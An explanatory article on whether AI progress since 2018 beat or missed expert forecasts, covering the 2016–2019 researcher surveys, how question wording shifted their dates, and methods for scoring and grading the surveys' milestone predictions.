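# Has AI progress since 2018 beaten or missed expert expectations?

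## What did experts expect of AI around 2018?

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London. Most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to be 50 or more years away. Since 2018, AI systems have passed many written tests years before forecasters expected, while driverless cars, household robots and several well-publicised promises have missed their dates. Whether AI has beaten or missed expectations depends a good deal on which of the several sets of expectations from around 2018 one uses.

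The year 2018 is a convenient baseline because experts who made forecasts between 2016 and 2019 did so before the transformer, the neural network design that underlies modern language models, had shown much of what it could do. Researchers at Google published the design in June 2017, and the first large language models to use it, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, followed in 2018. Three teams collected dated forecasts from AI researchers in surveys between 2016 and 2019, and in January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of his own dated predictions.

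In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) found little research on forecasting AI and judged most earlier attempts not very effective. The exception they gave was in a 1995 textbook, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine could beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. This method, called trend extrapolation, assumes that the past rate of change will continue. It worked for chess because chess programs have ratings to plot. There was no such rating for human-level AI, so people who wanted a date for it mostly asked experts.

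### Some terms

A milestone is a specific AI achievement, described closely enough that people can later judge whether it has happened. That judgement is called its resolution. "Translate as well as an unskilled person who is fluent in both languages" is specific enough to be a milestone, but "understand language" is too vague. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems, such as the collection of old Atari video games that many laboratories used in the 2010s. A benchmark score becomes a milestone only when somebody names a level to reach, such as beating professional game testers on every game.

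A capability is feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it, and deployed if it is in regular use outside the laboratory. Deployment can come years after feasibility, since a truck that drives itself well on a test route still needs permits, insurance and customers.

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Readers often mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. Someone whose median date for an event is 2026 thinks there is a 50% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2026, and may think 2023 and 2040 are both quite possible.

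### Whose expectations?

The phrase "experts expected" covers at least four kinds of people. AI researchers know the technology, but their survey answers are confidential and they lose nothing by being wrong. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the largest of these surveys, caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A third of respondents to the 2016 survey said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI would arrive.

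Professional forecasters have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The best of them, known as superforecasters, have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where organisers score every probability against what happened. But most are generalists who have to learn about AI as they go.

Company leaders with products to sell know their own plans better than any outsider, but their launch dates are part forecast and part sales pitch, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each. Their dates also tend to be for deployment (cars on the road, robots in homes), while researchers' dates are for feasibility. Public sceptics such as Brooks choose their own questions and often predict what will *not* happen before a given year.

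Around 2018, the general public seems to have expected human-level AI sooner than researchers did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machines. The median AI expert said 2061 and the median roboticist 2065, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing program said 2039. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, it would be about a decade earlier than Walsh's AI experts expected, but about a decade later than the readers did.

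### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the most discussed set of predicted dates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, they kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and didn't mention its subject in the invitation. They also compared the respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

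That check covers only who answered the survey, not who goes into AI research in the first place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

Each respondent saw a random part of the questionnaire. One part covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each person got four of them. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey with academic partners, gives the exact wording in a longer account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Another part asked about whole occupations, and a third about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task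 better and more cheaply than human workers". For HLMI, too, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption.

For each item, some respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50 percent.

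By this method, respondents expected AI to translate languages by 2024, write high-school history essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031, write a bestselling book by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. They put HLMI 45 years away, in about 2061, with a 10 percent chance of it arriving within nine years. They gave 20 of the 32 narrow tasks even odds of being achieved within a decade. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in 5.6 years, about four years before AI could write the history essay. They expected a top performance in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, to take almost 34 years, about as long as the bestseller.

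Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, warns against reading the published dates as a timetable, because the list mixes different sets of questions. Some covered narrow tasks, such as translation and writing essays or bestsellers, while others covered occupations, such as truck driving, retail and surgery, which usually involve much more than the task they are named for. In the 2016 results, AI research looks much harder to automate than mathematical research, but the respondents had considered the whole job of an "AI researcher" and, for mathematics, only the proving of publishable theorems.

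### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 406 email addresses at three AI conferences and received 164 complete survey responses. Instead of focusing on single achievements, they mostly asked what share of all the tasks that people are paid to do AI could feasibly perform. The median answers were 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent of human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50, so they expected going from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent. This matters for definitions like that of HLMI, which require AI to do *every* task.

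Forecasts also varied by conference. Two of the three conferences were large mainstream meetings in Stockholm, and the third was a smaller one in Prague devoted to human-level AI. Respondents in Prague expected every scenario sooner, with a narrower spread between their early and late dates. Some respondents were also overconfident. Of the 157 experts, 41 answered 0 or 100 percent to at least one of four near-term questions, two of which were about driverless cars.

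*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts collected in late 2019 from 296 authors at the same two conferences as the 2016 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, and Zhang and colleagues read this as stability. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet, since machines had to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the 2016 wording required every task. Getting practically the same date for an easier target suggests either that researchers had become more cautious or that they don't weigh definitions very closely.

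Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, using the original definition of HLMI. Forty-nine gave answers that the team could match with their earlier ones. This group's median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, even though the first transformer language models had appeared in the intervening three years. The shift is not statistically significant in so small a sample.

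For individual milestones, the main sample moved the other way. It gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey for 13 of the 18 milestones that both covered, even though the new question was stricter, requiring a milestone to be "achieved and made public" rather than just feasible. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be due to transformer-based advances in language processing.

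It is unclear how much of this was a real change of mind. Respondents who gave probabilities in 2019 considered spans of 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, which might well have shifted the fitted curves even if nobody had changed their view. When the re-contacted respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, they generally moved their milestones later. The stricter wording may explain that, but the later dates do not suggest that the field anticipated the language models.

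### How the wording moved the dates

The two ways of asking for a date ought to agree. Someone who gives an event an even chance of happening within 40 years should answer "40 years" to one question and "50 percent" to the other. The respondents of 2016 did no such thing. When the question was by what date HLMI would have a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 40 years. When the question was how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30 percent. (The comparison is this neat by accident: the team had meant to ask about 50 years, and a typo made it 40.)

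Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it asks. The respondents were split at random, which rules out the explanation that one half contained more optimists. The table compares Grace and colleagues' waits until a 50% chance, which average over both ways of asking, with the raw medians that AI Impacts published. All waits are counted from 2016.

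| Item | Kind of question | Published even-odds wait | Median answer for the 50 percent date | Median answer for a fixed span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | task | 8 years | 7 years | 50% within 10 years |
| High-school essay | task | 9.6 years | 7 years | 50% within 20 years |
| Truck driver | occupation | about 11 years | 10 years | 50% within 10 years |
| Bestselling fiction | task | 33 years | 30 years | 25% within 20 years, 62.5% within 50 |
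| Surgeon | occupation | about 37 years | 30 years | 50% within 50 years |
| HLMI | all tasks | 45 years | 40 years | 30% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | all occupations | 122 years | 90 years | 3% within 50 years |

The size of the effect varies. For truck drivers the two halves agree at the 50 percent mark, while for surgeons they are 20 years apart. Where they differ, the people asked for probabilities nearly always give later dates. Nobody knows which form of the question gives the better forecast. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research literature and averaged the two. The gap remained in their 2023 survey despite greater familiarity with AI, with one form giving 17 years until HLMI and the other 34.

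The last two rows of the table are odder still, because respondents put full automation of labour 77 years after HLMI. Full automation means machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Respondents who were asked about full automation first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps people think of difficulties when they consider specific jobs that they overlook when they read the word "task", though Grace and colleagues, who found the same gap in 2022 and 2023, say they do not know the cause.

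The same survey answers give different dates depending on how they are combined. For AI writing a bestselling novel, the original paper averaged the probabilities and got 2049, while the reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues took the median of the parameters of the individual curves and got 2059. Averages also hide differences between groups. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of all respondents guessed that their views did not differ much from those of the typical AI researcher.

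The expert expectation from the 2016 survey is therefore a range. The survey gives waits of 30, 40, 45, 74, 90 or 122 years for roughly the same event, and each figure fairly reflects what AI researchers expected. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI dates have circulated far more widely than the much later dates for full automation. He advises against reducing the results to a single median year, and recommends giving two points on the forecast curve along with the spread of opinion among respondents.

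The choice also matters for short-range forecasts. Researchers who named a date for the high-school essay in effect predicted 2023, while those who gave probabilities didn't reach 50% until 2036. A system that wrote such an essay in 2023 would be on time by the first forecast and thirteen years early by the second.

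## How can a forecaster be right about the direction and wrong about the date?

A researcher whose median date for the high-school essay was 2036 could be right about the direction, that it would happen, and still be many years off on the date. Someone who forecasts several milestones also predicts their order, and can do well on one of these three parts and badly on another.

Here is an invented example. In 2000, Ruth and Tom each write down dates for three milestones, all of which later happen.

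| Invented milestone | Ruth's date | Tom's date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine answers a bank's phone calls | 2002 | 2016 | 2004 |
| Machine translates a novel | 2004 | 2008 | 2008 |
| Robot cleans a hotel room | 2008 | 2004 | 2016 |

Ruth and Tom were both right about the direction. Ruth also had the order right, but everything took twice as long as she expected. Tom had the order backwards, even though he got one date exactly right and the average wait he predicted, a little over nine years, matched the real one. An employer who trusted Ruth would have retrained staff in a sensible order but too soon, while one who trusted Tom would have retrained the hotel cleaners twelve years early and the call-centre staff twelve years late.

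### Why direction alone earns little credit

A forecast that something will happen eventually is very hard to prove wrong, because an event that hasn't happened yet still might. A forecast with a deadline is nearly as hard to prove wrong if the forecaster postpones the deadline every year. It therefore helps to track the slip rate, which is the number of years a predicted date moves later for each year that passes.

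Vague wording has much the same effect. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He learned little of value, partly because so many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check. Muehlhauser adds that people arguing about whether long-range forecasting works mostly cite a few hits or a few misses that suit their case.

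A precise forecast can still be too easy. Muehlhauser's example is the forecast that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Testing whether a forecaster knew anything requires comparing the forecast with one that takes no thought. The two obvious baselines are predicting no change and extrapolating the trend.

Suppose a benchmark score was 40 percent in 2018, 50 percent in 2019 and 60 percent in 2020. A forecaster predicts 70 percent for 2022, and the actual score is 85 percent. The forecaster was right that the score would rise, and the 15-point error is smaller than the 25-point error from assuming no change. But it is three times the 5-point error from extending the trend in a straight line to 80 percent. Forecasters often express such comparisons as a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the error of the rival prediction. Here the skill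 score is 0.4 against no change and −2 against the trend.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions about world affairs from specialists and checked them against what happened. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine that summarised the study, the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

Tetlock could also compare his experts with chance, because each of his questions had a fixed list of answers. If the only options are that a country's borders will shrink, stay the same or grow, a random guess is right a third of the time. Questions about dates have no such list, and it isn't obvious what a random guess at the year of human-level AI would be.

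For a milestone with no trend line, "no change" means that it won't be reached in the period. Over a short period this forecast is hard to beat, because most of the things people predict don't happen in any given year. A no-earlier-than forecast, such as "not before 2030", is identical to "no change" until that date. A sceptic who makes one therefore shows some skill only if other people's forecasts, or the trend, pointed to an earlier date.

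### The Brier score and calibration

Meteorologists had to work out how to score probabilities before other forecasters did, because they issue so many forecasts. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would try to get a good score instead of predicting the weather as well as they could. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed a score that they could not improve by stating probabilities they didn't believe.

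In its modern form, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for a person who couldn't tell which occasions were more likely to be rainy.

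Squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If the penalty were just the gap, saying 70 percent would bring an average penalty of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while saying 100 percent would bring only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. With squared gaps, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for saying 100 percent. In general, someone who believes p and says q can expect a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

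Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper score as one on which nobody can expect to do better than by reporting their true belief. They also point out that two proper scores may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore pick the score before looking at the results.

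A good Brier score requires more than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel call miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is largest when half of them happen. The Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty.

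In a hypothetical example, three forecasters judge ten milestones, five of which happen. The second and third forecasters rate the same five milestones as likely and the other five as unlikely. Four of the likely milestones happen, and one of the unlikely ones does.

| What the forecaster says | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
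| 80% for the likely five, 20% for the others | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% for the likely five, 0% for the others | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which milestones will happen. Muehlhauser gives the similar example of a person who assigns a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. The forecaster in the last row knows just as much as the one above but is overconfident, and so loses almost half of the advantage.

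### Scoring a whole range of dates

A Brier score needs a deadline, such as "by the end of 2026". But the choice of deadline can determine which forecaster scores better, and a forecaster who was off by one year gets the same score as one who was off by thirty if both were on the wrong side of it. Scoring the forecasts across all possible deadlines avoids both problems.

Let F(s) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the event happening by time s. It starts near 0 and rises towards 1. The outcome can be drawn as a line too, at 0 until the event happens and at 1 from then on. At each moment, the squared gap between the two lines is the Brier score for that deadline. Adding up the gaps over all time gives

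score = ∫ (F(s) − 1 if the event has happened by s, else F(s) − 0)² ds

Statisticians call this the continuous ranked probability score. If time is measured in years, so is the score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that for a forecaster who names a single date with complete confidence, the score equals the size of the error, so missing by four years scores 4.

Suppose forecaster A spreads the probability of an event evenly over the next 10 years, and forecaster B spreads it evenly over the next 20. A then gives the event a probability of s/10 of happening by year s, and B gives it s/20. The event happens in year 4.

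For the first four years the outcome line is at 0, so A's penalty is the integral of (s/10)², which is 0.21. From year 4 to year 10 the line is at 1, and the integral of (1 − s/10)² adds 0.72, for a total of 0.93. B's penalty is smaller before the event, at 0.05, but it grows by 3.41 over the next sixteen years as B's probability slowly rises to 1, for a total of 3.47. Both said that the event would happen and gave year 4 some probability, but B's penalty is nearly four times A's.

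The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on how much probability the forecaster gave to the moment when the event happened. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a version of it. It works less well for dates because it gives no credit for near misses. A gave no probability to anything after year 10, so if the event came in year 11, A would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. On the score used here, A would get 4.33, which is poor but in proportion to the mistake.

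Few people give a whole probability curve. The 2016 survey asked for three points on it, and whoever scores the answers has to fill in the rest. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's narrow tasks for the research group Rethink Priorities, used the probability at the last point reached. If respondents gave a task a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted the forecast as 10 percent at five and a half years. A straight line between the two points would give 24 percent. If the task had happened by then, the squared error would be 0.81 with his method and 0.57 with the straight line. Levermore acknowledges that his rounding makes the experts look more cautious than they were.

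### Events that have not happened yet

Many of the most interesting forecasts about AI are still unresolved, which is a common problem in long-range forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long range subjective probability*, scored forecasts that experts had given Tetlock in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could check until 2022. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked forecasting specialists to rate the importance of research questions about AI forecasting. The question of how to validate forecasts rated highest, at 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it.

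A scorer can wait for the event to happen, but the fact that it hasn't happened yet is already evidence. Suppose A and B's event has not happened by year 8. A gave an 80 percent chance that it would have happened by then, and B gave 40 percent. The outcome after year 8 is still unknown, so the scorer stops the integral there. A gets 1.71 and B gets 0.43. Lower scores are better, so B, who expected slower progress, is well ahead and will stay ahead for as long as the event doesn't happen.

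Doctors who predict how long patients will live have the same difficulty, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati and colleagues (2018) proposed a score that stops the integral for those patients and runs it to the end for those who died. They claimed that this score was proper, meaning that the true forecast gets the best score on average. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that it is not. In their example, the true forecast scored 3.88 and a false one scored 1.65, where lower is better.

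B could exploit the flaw by lying about the later years. B knows that the scoring will take place in year 8 and believes there is a 40 percent chance of the event by then, but claims to be certain that it will have happened by year 8 exactly. If the event hasn't happened, the integral stops before the false claim is penalized. If it has, the claim removes B's penalty for all the years after 8. The lie lowers B's expected score from 1.75 to 1.17.

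The remedy is to stop the integral at the same date for every event, whether or not it has happened. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, which is to cut off each forecast in the same way as the observations before scoring it. With a cut-off in year 8, the scores for an event in year 4 change a little for A and a lot for B.

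| What happened | Where the integral stops | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in year 4 | when both forecasts reach 100% | 0.93 | 3.47 |
| Event in year 4 | year 8 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| No event by year 8 | year 8 | 1.71 | 0.43 |

The top row is fine for a question that everyone would have waited to see settled. Any list of AI milestones from 2016 or 2018 now mixes settled and open questions, so the fair comparison for such a list uses the lower two rows.

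The cut-off date for scoring forecasts also has to be independent of events, which can be done by fixing it in advance. If someone decides to score forecasts in the week after a spectacular AI release, the timing will make the cautious forecasters look bad.

### The pace factor

A score measures how bad a set of forecasts was, but not whether they were too early or too late. To find that out, we can multiply all of a forecaster's waiting times by the same number, trying different numbers until we find the one that gives the best score. That number is the pace factor. A pace factor above 1 means the forecasts were too early, and one below 1 means they were too late.

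Ruth predicted waits of 2, 4 and 8 years, but the real ones were 4, 8 and 16, so her errors add up to 14 years. Multiplying her waits by 1.5 reduces the total to 7, multiplying by 2 reduces it to 0, and multiplying by 3 brings it back to 14, so her pace factor is 2. Multiplying barely helps Tom, because a pace factor can correct only the speed of a forecast and he got the order wrong. His errors add up to 24 years, and the best multiple, a quarter, still leaves 21.

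When a forecast gives probabilities, rescaling its waits stretches or squeezes the whole curve. Halving B's waits turns B's forecast into A's and improves the score for an event in year 4 from 3.47 to 0.93. Levermore did a coarse version of this with the 2016 survey, multiplying and dividing the experts' waits by 1.2 and by 1.5, and found that none of the four changes improved the experts' score.

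The calculation also has to include milestones that have not happened yet. Fitting the factor only to those that have happened leaves out the slow ones and makes the forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

A pace factor near 1 can also result from two large errors that cancel out. If AI passed written tests in half the time that experts expected but took twice as long as they expected on robotics tasks, the experts could seem to have judged its speed rather well. Calculating a separate factor for each kind of task is safer, if there are enough milestones of each kind to make that worthwhile.

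### The shuffle test

We can test whether a forecaster predicted the order well by randomly shuffling their dates among the milestones many times. If the original forecast scores much better than most of the shuffled ones, the forecaster knew something about which milestones would come first. The shuffled forecasts provide a random baseline, which questions about dates otherwise lack.

Three dates can be assigned to three milestones in six ways. Doubling Ruth's waits corrects for pace, and her order then has a total error of 0 years, while the other five orders have errors between 8 and 24 years. Tom's order ties for the worst, at 24. Correcting for pace first matters because, with Ruth's original dates, her correct order has a total error of 14 years, the same as three of the five wrong orders. When every date is too early, changing which date goes with which milestone hardly affects the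 total error.

A perfect result on three milestones means little, since one in six random arrangements of the dates would match it. Thirty milestones have far too many arrangements to list, so an analyst instead shuffles the dates a few thousand times and counts how often the shuffled dates score better than the forecaster's. Levermore shuffled the survey dates only once. The shuffled dates scored worse than the real ones, which is mildly encouraging, but a single shuffle could score unusually well or badly by chance.

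Another way to judge order is to count how often, in a pair of events, the one the forecaster expected sooner came first. Medical statisticians use a measure like this, called concordance, but it is a poor measure of a forecast's overall quality. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a deliberately false forecast scored 0.749 on one version of concordance, while the true forecast scored 0.541. Order is worth measuring separately, but it can't replace a score on the dates.

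### Counting the median dates met

The simplest way to check a forecaster's median dates is to count how many milestones arrived by them. If the dates are well calibrated, about half should have. But it is easy to count the wrong milestones.

Counting only the milestones whose forecast dates have passed can hide evidence that a forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. For example, a forecaster might give median dates for 20 milestones. Eight years later, ten of those dates have passed, and five of the ten milestones arrived on time, which is the share expected if the medians were accurate. But six of the other ten milestones have also happened, all before their median dates, and the count leaves them out.

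Adding the early arrivals isn't enough by itself, though, because counting only the milestones that have happened exaggerates how pessimistic the forecaster was. Suppose one of the ten due milestones came late, so that 12 of the 20 have now happened. Of those 12, 11 arrived by their median date. But a milestone whose median date is still in the future can only have arrived early or not at all, and the count leaves out the ones that haven't arrived.

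The number of milestones that happened should be compared with the number the forecaster expected by today, which is the sum of the probabilities for all 20. Suppose the forecaster gave each of the ten due milestones a 60 percent chance of having happened by now, and each of the other ten a 20 percent chance. The forecaster then expected 6 plus 2, or 8 milestones, and 12 happened. Progress was faster than the forecaster expected, and the whole error is in the milestones with later dates.

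### Who decides whether it happened?

All of these methods depend on agreement about which events have taken place, but people often disagree about AI milestones. The 2016 survey's questions were about feasibility, which no outsider can observe directly. Levermore counted only publicly disclosed results and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by early 2023, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 15.

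A disagreement of that kind can reverse the result of comparing the same two forecasts. Suppose one judge decides that the event A and B forecast happened in year 4, and another judge, looking at the same system in year 8, decides that it still falls short. A wins by 0.91 to 2.03 under the first ruling, and B wins by 0.43 to 1.71 under the second.

More exact wording helps, but even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. It seems best to have several people judge each AI milestone without seeing the forecasts, and to calculate scores under both a strict and a generous reading. If the two readings produce different winners, the data can't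 settle the question.

### Thirty outcomes with one cause

The thirty milestones provide less evidence than thirty separate tests would, because many of the tasks in the 2016 survey turned out to depend on language models. A good enough model can write essays, answer factual questions and produce computer code, so several milestones were reached together once such models worked. Levermore found that text generation and coding had moved faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly, which may be closer to two independent surprises than to thirty.

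If a forecaster gives each of 30 milestones a 50 percent chance, and the milestones are independent, the chance that 25 or more of them happen is about 1 in 6,000. Anyone who saw that many happen would conclude that the forecaster had been far too pessimistic.

Now suppose that the milestones all depend on one breakthrough, which has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, each milestone has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Every milestone still has a 50 percent chance overall, so the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. But the chance that 25 or more of them happen is now 46 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to have badly underestimated progress nearly half the time, and to have badly overestimated it most of the rest of the time.

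If any two of n outcomes have a correlation of r, the average of all n is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. In this example r is 0.64, so the 30 milestones are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, they would be equivalent to fewer than eight.

The Brier score and the score for dates remain proper under these conditions, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but we can be less confident in the result. The shuffle test also becomes less reliable. If a forecaster put all the language tasks early and they all came early, that may be one good guess counted ten times. One can shuffle whole groups of related milestones instead, but four groups have only 24 possible orders, so a forecaster who got the order exactly right would still have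 had a 1 in 24 chance of doing so by luck.

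## Did the milestones that researchers forecast in 2016 arrive on time?

By early 2023, AI had achieved about as many of the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey as respondents had forecast, but often different ones. AI systems wrote code and answered open-ended questions years before the median forecast dates. But none had beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had expected to happen within about four years.

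The fullest check is Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks by February 2023 and estimated that respondents had expected about 9. The survey was six and a half years old by then, but he used its forecasts for five and a half years because it counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could build the system within a year.

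Levermore used only the answers of respondents who had named dates, because the shortest period in the other version of the question didn't end until mid-2026. The table gives AI Impacts' figures for the median answers to both versions, along with Levermore's verdicts.

| Kind | Task | Years until a 10, 50 and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Happened by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
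| Language and code | Translate a newly found language from one parallel text | 10, 20, 50 | 20% | no |
| Language and code | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 50% | no |
| Language and code | Do telephone banking as well as staff | 3, 6, 10 | 40% | no |
| Language and code | Answer simple factual questions | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | yes |
| Language and code | Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | yes |
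| Language and code | Answer questions with no settled answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 40% | yes |
| Language and code | Write a high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 25% | no |
| Language and code | Write a bestselling novel or story | 10, 30, 50 | 1% | no |
| Language and code | Explain a machine's moves in a game | 5, 10, 15 | 30% | yes |
| Language and code | Write simple Python programs | 3, 10, 20 | 50% | yes |
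| Language and code | Learn to sort very long lists | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | yes |
| Images and sound | Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 30% | no |
| Images and sound | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 5, 10, 20 | 65% | yes |
| Images and sound | Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | no |
| Images and sound | Compose a top-forty song | 5, 10, 20 | 27.5% | no |
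| Images and sound | Imitate a particular artist's songs | 5, 10, 20 | 60% | no |
| Images and sound | Group images of unseen objects | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | yes |
| Images and sound | Recognise an object after one picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | 25% | no |
| Images and sound | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 50% | yes |
| Maths and physics | Prove publishable theorems | 10, 50, 90 | 5% | no |
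| Maths and physics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | 5% | no |
| Maths and physics | Work out the laws of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | 20% | no |
| Games | Win at Go with only human amounts of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% | no |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2, 5, 10 | 70% | no |
| Games | Play an unfamiliar game after ten minutes | 5, 10, 15 | 25% | no |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2, 4, 6 | 90% | no |
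| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | no |
| Games | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2, 5, 10 | 40% | no |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% | yes |
| Robotics | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | 55% | no |
| Robotics | Win a 5 km race on two legs | 5, 10, 20 | 30% | no |
| Robotics | Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 57.5% | no |

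The median forecast dates had passed for eight tasks. AI had achieved four of them (grouping unseen objects, sorting lists, simple factual questions and poker) but not the other four (StarCraft, Angry Birds, fast Atari learning and laundry). Accurate medians should produce an even split like this. AI achieved another six tasks before their median dates, which were all ten years after the forecasts were made.

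The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted 11 tasks as achieved, the extra one being the essay, and found six forecasts too early and six too late. He and Levermore had discussed the verdicts with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

### Did the dates beat a guess?

Levermore gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and concluded that they had done fairly well. Always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25, but that is easy to beat when only 10 of 32 milestones happen. Someone who expected about 9 of them to happen, but knew nothing about the individual tasks, could have given each a 28 percent chance and scored 0.22. The respondents predicted the total well, but their separate dates for each task added almost no accuracy.

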